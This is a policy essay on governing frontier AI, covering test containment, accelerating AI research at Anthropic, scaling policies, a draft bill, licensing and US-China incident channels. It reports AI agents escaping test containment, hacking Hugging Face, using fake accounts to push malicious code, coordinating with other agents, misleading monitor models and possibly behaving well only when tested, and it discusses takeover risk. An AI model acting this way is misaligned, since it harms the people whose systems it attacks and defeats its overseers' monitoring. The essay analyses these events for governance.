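In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had the same tool. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in June that the model's jump in exploiting flaws was real but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic had limited the danger, whatever its size, because it knew who the users were and could cut them off. It showed how quickly it could cut off access in June, when it withdrew two later models for all users within days of an order from the American government.

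Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and run them on their own machines. The developer cannot recall those copies if somebody discovers a dangerous ability the next day. For misuse, hosting a model is therefore a bounded trial, while publishing its weights is closer to releasing an organism that spreads.

When the risk is loss of control, the limits on a test must contain the system being tested. Scientific American reports that tests went wrong at several developers and at AISI. OpenAI's agents escaped their containment, Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected models to the internet, and AISI did so deliberately. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. This is fairly encouraging because organisations can fix it.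 AISI is introducing real-time monitoring of tests, and its staff must now justify internet access each time.

But the monitor is often another AI model that reads the first model's reasoning, and that reasoning can mislead it. For example, Mythos 5 reasoned that the maintainer must be an invented character because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many real programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

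AISI's 122 runs were not separate small trials either, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, goes further. In a podcast interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that people might have very little chance of controlling a superintelligent system even if its developer had trained it entirely inside a data centre. If he is right, the trial stops being bounded at some point between today's models and that system. Past that point, testing fewer copies would not help, just as shrinking the trial did not help in the worked example when any trial could cause the whole damage. Nobody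 knows where that point is, which is a reason to strengthen containment well before models approach it.

Trials are easiest to contain when the risk is slow social harm. One country can keep chatbots out of primary schools while its neighbour allows them, and either can later reverse its decision. Comparison becomes impossible only if every country adopts the same product at once.

### Timely revision

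The best public evidence on how fast lead time is shrinking is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. They estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI's help with the research accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

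METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. The central figure is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It falls to 1.4 if the analysts include other developers' models, and it is unclear how far results on tasks with clear answers carry over to messier work (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Still, the estimate is higher than the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted for this year (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

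Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress requires research labour to become about ten times as productive. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and better methods, and AI help speeds up only the methods, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²). Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about twelvefold.

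Cotra writes that if the gain keeps compounding, simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Continued compounding is a weak assumption, because in her model, doubling output again with the same computing power would require quadrupling labour again. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check how strong that finding is.

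Even without compounding, a regulator who reviews the rules every two years now sees about as much change between reviews as four years used to bring, at least at Anthropic. The responses of the last two years show how much time different bodies need:

| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| AISI stops its test after the alert | 1 hour |
| Anthropic withdraws two models on the American government's order | Days |
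| AISI explains the causes of the July incident | 12 weeks |
| METR assesses the speed-up at Anthropic and publishes | 12 weeks |
| California's law, from signature to effect | 3 months |
| New York's law, from passage to effect | 18 months |
| The EU's code, from the drafters' opening meeting in September 2024 to the first possible fine | 22 months |

Information also arrives late. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that would have seemed harmless a year earlier.

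Whether all this is fast enough depends on the lead time, about which experts disagree widely. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened his November 2026 lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be no more able to stop them than one person could stop the American military. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his estimates as 10% within a year and, if AI companies fail to take steps against it, nearly 50% within three.

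The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), published much later dates in June. Assuming that AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

These answers contradict each other less than they seem to. An AI system could be dangerous because it excels at hacking and AI research while still being a mediocre lawyer. The panel also gave its answers in April and May, before METR's report. But the gap is too wide for these differences to explain fully, and someone who expects 2047 has to think a takeover by 2029 rather unlikely.

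For a regime that revises its rules every two years, the difference is between one revision and ten. If Christiano's figures are right and the risk is about equal in the second and third years, there is roughly a 30% chance that the takeover comes before the first revision. A regulator who thinks there is only a 10% chance that he is right, and otherwise sees no danger so soon, would still put the chance at about 3%. That is high for an irreversible harm, so the regulator can conclude that a two-year cycle is too slow for loss of control without settling the dispute.

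Misuse of hosted models suits experimentalist governance better, because the company can change its filters overnight, whatever legislators do. Slow social harm allows time for several revisions, though the record on lead and tobacco suggests that governments may waste that time.

### Advance default

With a new AI model, the default in most places is release: if nobody acts, the company puts it on the market.

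The EU comes closest to an exception, since the European Commission can have a model withdrawn. But the Commission has to build a case first, and until then each company decides which risks are acceptable. American states can punish a company under their laws for a missing report, but they can't stop a dangerous model. The June order stopped two models, but nobody had established it in advance, so it wasn't a default.

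Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended starting with disclosure. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, he argues that transparency laws such as California's produce the evidence legislators need for stricter rules later, while detailed rules written too soon could end up as "safety theater" and are hard to repeal. The article agrees that this is sensible in general but argues that it doesn't fit his own forecast that powerful AI is one or two years away.

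The timeline supports the objection. New York's reporting duties begin in January 2027, so legislators would not have a year of reports until January 2028. If a stricter law then took as long as the first to go from passage to effect, it would not bind anyone until the middle of 2029. That is a few months before Christiano's three years run out, and too late on Amodei's estimate. Drafting and passing the stricter law would add further delay.

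Loss of control also has its own gap, because the most capable models run inside the companies before any release, and it is unclear whether the EU's law covers them there. Christiano would put the default at this stage. He told Patel that the companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that they should stop "right now". No law requires this.

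The EU has set a few defaults in advance for slow social harm, such as its ban on social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour and treat them worse for it. Elsewhere the lack of a default matters less, because a legislature that acts late can still prevent most of the future harm.

### Independent errors

Several bodies now look at the same evidence and sometimes disagree, which is a good sign. AISI and Anthropic investigated the July incident separately, though they shared transcripts and discussed their findings, and METR is to review it too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested but disagreed on why its successors behaved better. Anthropic gives more credit to improved training, while AISI thinks the models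 may be noticing the tests.

Their tools are much less independent than their opinions. AISI ran its simulations on a version of Petri, an auditing program that originated at Anthropic. Opus 5, an Anthropic model, played the auditor and classified the results, and it was also one of the eight models under test. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the figures are hardly flattering to Anthropic. But if Opus 5 fails to recognise some kind of misconduct, perhaps because it reasons in the same way as the model being tested, the error affects both the staging of the test and the scoring. A second team with the same setup would reproduce the error.

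The four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records show the same weakness. All of them happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake while telling them that they had no connection. (Anthropic later had Claude search 9.2 million suspicious transcripts for similar cases. It found no others as bad, but this again was a Claude model judging Claude models.)

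Frontier AI also has few evaluators that could disagree with one another. METR lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is a partner of AISI, belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If METR overlooks something, nearly everyone who might have corrected it could overlook it too.

Misuse is somewhat easier for outsiders to study, because thousands of independent security researchers look for the flaws that hackers would exploit. Slow social harm is easier still, because economists, teachers and doctors in many countries can study it with their own data and don't need permission to examine a model.

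### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR let Anthropic remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment. In return, METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

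There is a serious reason for the deletions. If the evidence shows which methods made research faster, publishing it would help rivals go faster too and shorten the lead time for everyone. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell which consideration decided a particular deletion. Peer review suffers in either case. The operator of a nuclear plant can describe a corroded pipe without helping anyone build a better reactor, but a description of a danger in AI research may also show others how to create it.

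Readers have to take some conclusions on trust because the evidence for them was removed. The missing parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, so Cotra, who works at METR, could repeat that conclusion but not evaluate it. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, which makes it more important that other people see it.

An earlier case shows that outsiders' access still helps when the public sees little. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it said a factor above two was plausible, although it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator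 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have found this themselves and had to wait from mid-July until 5 November to hear of it. By then Anthropic was close to declaring the threshold met.

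Companies seem readier to disclose how their models misbehave than how fast the models are improving, and a regime needs both kinds of information to act in time. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the danger that agents inside the companies might escape control. METR states that, apart from omissions marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

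Rivals can't review evidence that would help them compete, so the reviewer has to be someone who is allowed to read everything and isn't building a model. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report. A standing panel of government experts sworn to secrecy could compare several companies. It would meet the requirement for knowledgeable judges, but it could tell each company very little of what it learned from the others, so it would give up the lesson-sharing that Sabel and Zeitlin wanted from peer review.

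### Full coverage

Supporters of the present arrangements can point out that the most capable systems are the most likely to escape control, and that only a handful of companies can build them. A government wouldn't need a world treaty to cover those companies, at least for now.

Even among them, coverage is incomplete. No Chinese developer has signed the EU's code, and the American state laws have little power over companies outside the United States. Theft could also undo the advantage of a small group. Christiano fears that China could steal a superintelligent system during its development, after which the companies that built it could no longer slow down, even if they saw their models going wrong. As with solar geoengineering, the least cautious participant determines the outcome.

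The gap is widest for misuse, because some developers publish their models' weights. The Chinese company Moonshot offers the most favourable case. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, although no foreign regulator could have made it do so. The model scored 81% on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33%, and would have scored 90.5% without the removal. The precaution therefore reduced a gain of nearly sixty points by about ten, and Moonshot published the weights in November.

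Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further. In October AISI reported that removing dangerous data works well as a safeguard for published models that design proteins, but may not survive further training. This result may not apply exactly to chatbots, which differ from protein models. If it does, anyone with the weights could undo the safeguard by restoring the missing knowledge.

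Restricting hosted models can still give defenders time before published models catch up. If the gap were eight months, software companies would have that long to repair the flaws the restricted model had found, as the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview were meant to do. The delay helps a good deal against hacking but much less against a new pathogen, because health services can't repair a weakness in people's bodies before they know what will attack it.

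Rules on slow social harm don't need to cover as many countries. A country that limits how employers use AI to hire and dismiss people protects its own workers even if no other country follows, although some employers may move away.

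## Designs that act on expected danger

Frontier AI falls furthest short on timing, advance defaults and coverage. Several proposals would address these gaps by having regulators or companies act on forecasts, before anyone is harmed. The proposals differ in who makes the forecast, what counts as a warning sign and what action must follow.

### How early a trigger has to be

An advance trigger is a rule, agreed beforehand, that requires a measure when a stated sign appears, before anyone has shown harm. In AI policy it is usually an if-then commitment, under which a developer must take a certain precaution if a model can do a certain thing. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a rule, because those who think the sign will never appear expect that the measure will never be required. Nobody then has to negotiate the measure after the sign appears.

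A warning sign must come early enough to leave time for the precaution. Suppose testers score a dangerous ability on a scale where harm becomes possible at 64, and the score doubles every six months. If the protections take a year to build, the developer has to start when the score reaches 16, because it will double twice in that year. If progress then speeds up and the score doubles every three months, it will double four times in a year, so the developer should have started at 4. If the developer still waits for 16, it will have only six months to build the protections.

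A trigger tied to a fixed level of ability comes too late when progress accelerates. One remedy is to tie the trigger to a forecast.

### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. Gains multiply, so if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement from more computing power and better methods, a year at double the pace would bring an improvement of about 81-fold.

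Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second a trend.

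The argument for using a forecast is that benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them. But the forecast may not have been early. Cotra reads METR's figures as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress. Outsiders also can't check the forecast, because Anthropic has not said which future models it covers, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR lists forecasts among the material it could not publish.

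Crossing the threshold doesn't trigger a halt. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, tougher tests of its own safeguards, and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also promises outside review of its risk reports, but its detailed rule on review refers to models that cross the threshold, and Anthropic says its newest model has not crossed it.

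Anthropic has promised to delay development in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has strong safety measures, and its own are weaker. The most likely situation, in which Anthropic has several close rivals whose caution is hard to judge, meets neither condition. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

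The company can also change this threshold, and did so in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if AI tools make it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That is defensible, but Anthropic wrote the rule it must obey, changed it and judged whether it applied. An Anthropic employee, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company has always been able to revise its commitments.

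### The draft bill and imminent risk

The AI bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, a draft of which Politico published on 16 October, would allow action only at a much later sign of danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

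*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) adds that outside evaluators would assess each of the most powerful models every 180 days and that the first suspension would last 45 days. Rijo treated Anthropic's authorship as unverified because the 37-page draft never names the company. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, has since described the draft as the company's policy ideas translated into legislative language.

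| | Anthropic's policy | The draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophe |
| Who decides | Anthropic | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Earliest action | Before the models in question exist | When the catastrophe is close |
| Effect | More security, monitoring and review | Suspension, at first for 45 days |

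The November declaration could not have supported a petition under the bill, because faster research is not in itself an imminent threat to 50 people. METR likewise treated the threshold and the risk of catastrophe as separate questions when it reviewed the July models.

Late evidence is good enough when stopping the model also stops the danger. If criminals are using a hosted model to attack hospitals, a court that acts within days can prevent most of the harm. But a court can't recall weights that a developer has already published, or undo what a misaligned model did while helping to build its successor. Regular evaluations might also detect a danger too late, since a model that becomes dangerous the day after one evaluation could run for almost six months before the next, unless an incident alerted somebody.

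Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the draft, sets a lower bar. In it, the company says governments should be able to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", without requiring the risk to be imminent.

Critics also object to how the court would decide. In Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that judges would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. They would also give no deference to the department or the evaluators. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on security and automated research, which he thinks improve on its main rival, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act.

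Cimino's defence appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but with safeguards against abuse of so large a power. He agrees that the bar for using this power can't be so high that nobody ever uses it. Mowshowitz replies that workplace dangers are ordinary, and that even for those a judge can issue a restraining order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to block a model first and argue afterwards.

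The draft would also make the rules hard to revise, because only Congress could tighten them. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states could no longer write their own rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Cimino says Anthropic will rewrite the part on state laws so that states keep a role in setting evaluator standards.

### Licences

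Under licensing, a company must satisfy a regulator before it may train or release a model. The regulator can refuse permission without evidence of danger if the company hasn't shown that the model is safe. This provides immediate protection but makes permission slow to get. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, proposed a licensing system in a draft bill. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, the bill would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems by risk, monitor the hardware that runs them and use emergency powers against imminent threats.

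Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that a strict demand for proof of safety would, for the foreseeable future, forbid transformative AI, which they define as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They add that authoritarian states would probably carry on developing it, and that powerful AI in the right hands might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

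The regulator would also need a reliable test. If a dangerous model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, the regulator will license it and the public will trust it more. Licensing only at release comes too late to stop a model from escaping during development.

American policy currently takes the opposite approach. Hyperdimensional's *leviathan waking* quotes the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. One section of the order sets up voluntary testing in the 30 days before release and states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing.

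### Build capacity now, regulate later

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on being able to write and enforce good ones. Governments would protect whistleblowers, hire experts, test models, share information securely and require companies to report to them. Winter and Bullock argue that this work takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably miss its chance to act.

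The earlier example of a dangerous technology already in use shows what better preparation could be worth. Spending 12 now would make the technology safe, while waiting for research has an expected cost of 1.2 if the measure comes in time and 20 if it doesn't. With a 70% chance of being too late, waiting costs about 14.4, so the government should spend the 12 now. If better preparation reduced that chance to 30%, waiting would cost about 6.8. That is about 5 less than acting now, so the preparation is worth up to about 5.

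Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers and update that definition, because a fixed one can quickly become outdated. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

The plan's weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to use the capacity. Winter and Bullock include if-then rules among their tools, but they don't propose a specific sign or measure. Bullock concedes that he can't guarantee agreement on when AI has become advanced enough to make regulation a national security necessity. Governments that argue over that question could lose all the time they had gained.

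### Large developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes changing whom the rules cover. Laws that apply above a threshold of training computation assume that this computation determines how capable a model is. In September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which it had trained to work through a question before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Such models also improve when they get more computing power while answering, which a training threshold does not count.

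Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. In the United States, this would cover perhaps five to ten firms. Regulators would not need to wait for a finished model, which matters because dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training. They could also examine practices that aren't tied to any one model, such as how a company guards its research secrets.

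Spending indicates who might be dangerous but not how near the danger is. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the companies would have to do, so their trigger would need another rule to act as a default. The trigger would also miss a small group that retrains published weights or uses stolen methods.

### Private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball also proposes that private bodies oversee AI developers. Governments would authorise these bodies to certify developers who opt in, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The certifiers would decide what to look for and could change their standards without waiting for a legislature.

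Several certifiers with different methods might catch one another's mistakes, but they would also compete for clients. Bullock objects to the leaked bill, which would let evaluators certify themselves, because he expects them to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Governments could withdraw a certifier's authorisation, but they would normally learn that it was too lenient only after something went wrong. Certification is also voluntary, so the most reckless developer can skip it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) instead proposes a version that requires companies to buy oversight from a private regulator.

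### One international body

A central international body could in principle cover every developer. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the idea in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of other international regimes. A single institution would have more political power and avoid duplicated work. It could also stop governments and companies from shopping around for the most lenient forum. But it might be slow and brittle, and it would have to choose between strict rules and broad participation by states.

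They concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than having many separate institutions. For irreversible dangers, much depends on how the body would revise its rules. The ozone treaty's parties can tighten limits by a two-thirds vote that binds them all, whereas a body that needed unanimity could take years to make each change.

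### The designs against the six conditions

| Design | Early signals | Bounded trials | Timely revision | Advance default | Independent errors | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | Needs reliable ones | Only if the measure sets limits | Good if the trigger allows for acceleration | Yes, unless the developer can rewrite it | Poor if the developer judges itself | Only those who commit |
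| Licensing | Can act without them | Yes, if it covers training | Quick to protect, slow to permit | Yes | Poor, with one agency and one test | Within one country |
| Radical optionality | Improves them | No direct effect | Shortens response time | No | Better, with skilled state testers | Within one country |
| Rules for large developers | Reaches inside the company | Depends on the duties | Definition ages slowly | Depends on the duties | No direct effect | Misses small developers |
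| Private certification | Depends on the certifiers | Depends on the certifiers | Quick | Weak while voluntary | Possible, if methods differ | Weak while voluntary |
| International body | Could pool them | Could set common limits | Probably slow | Possible | Poor, if everyone uses one standard | Best, if every relevant state joins |

Some of these designs fit together. A spending threshold could identify the companies, an expert agency could read their reports, and an if-then rule could determine what happens next. A law would have to set the rule. Otherwise the companies could change it, as Anthropic changed its own.

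### What acting early can cost

A trigger based on forecasts will produce false alarms. Suppose 10% of suspected dangers are real, and a warning system catches 90% of those but also goes off for 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 suspicions, it will produce nine true alarms and 18 false ones, so two in three alarms are false. Acting on every alarm is still worthwhile if the burden of the measure is less than a third of the harm it would prevent in a real case. Logging and extra security easily meet that condition, but a long ban might not. Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier thresholds that trigger lighter versions of the measures, which would limit the burden when an alarm is false.

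Burdensome rules can also entrench large firms. A $20 million review would barely affect a company with revenue of $30 billion, but it would use up two fifths of the money of a start-up with $50 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would exempt the start-up, but it would also miss the start-up if it turned out to be dangerous.

Governments may abuse emergency powers too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that on 26 March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. That case and the unexplained order in June give Anthropic reason to want a judge involved.

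Whether a judge should review a block before or after it takes effect depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose a hearing takes three weeks and a model earns $200 million a week, so blocking it before the hearing costs $600 million. If the possible damage is $1 billion, the bill's minimum, blocking first is worth it only if the chance of damage during those weeks is above 60%. If the damage could be $100 billion, a chance above 0.6% is enough. A short block that expires unless a judge extends it would protect both the company and the public.

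The hardest objection is that rivals may defect, which would weaken every national measure. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* recounts that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slower pace after AI models broke out of their test environments at several companies. In the most striking case, 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Still, a company that slows down alone risks losing its lead. The essay proposes using trade to reach a deal with China on pace, much as trade limits brought states into the ozone treaty.

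### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have a limited arrangement of their own. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this.

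An incident channel can still be useful. A model that escapes from a laboratory in one country may attack computers in the other, and a quick message could keep officials from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. The channel could also be used to warn the other country's developers about a near miss before they repeat it. But it does not limit what either country's companies may build, and it helps only if governments learn of incidents promptly. Anthropic took seven months to discover the January break-in by one of its models. It would help if the two governments agreed in advance which incidents each must report and how soon, so that officials don't have to decide during a crisis whether to call.
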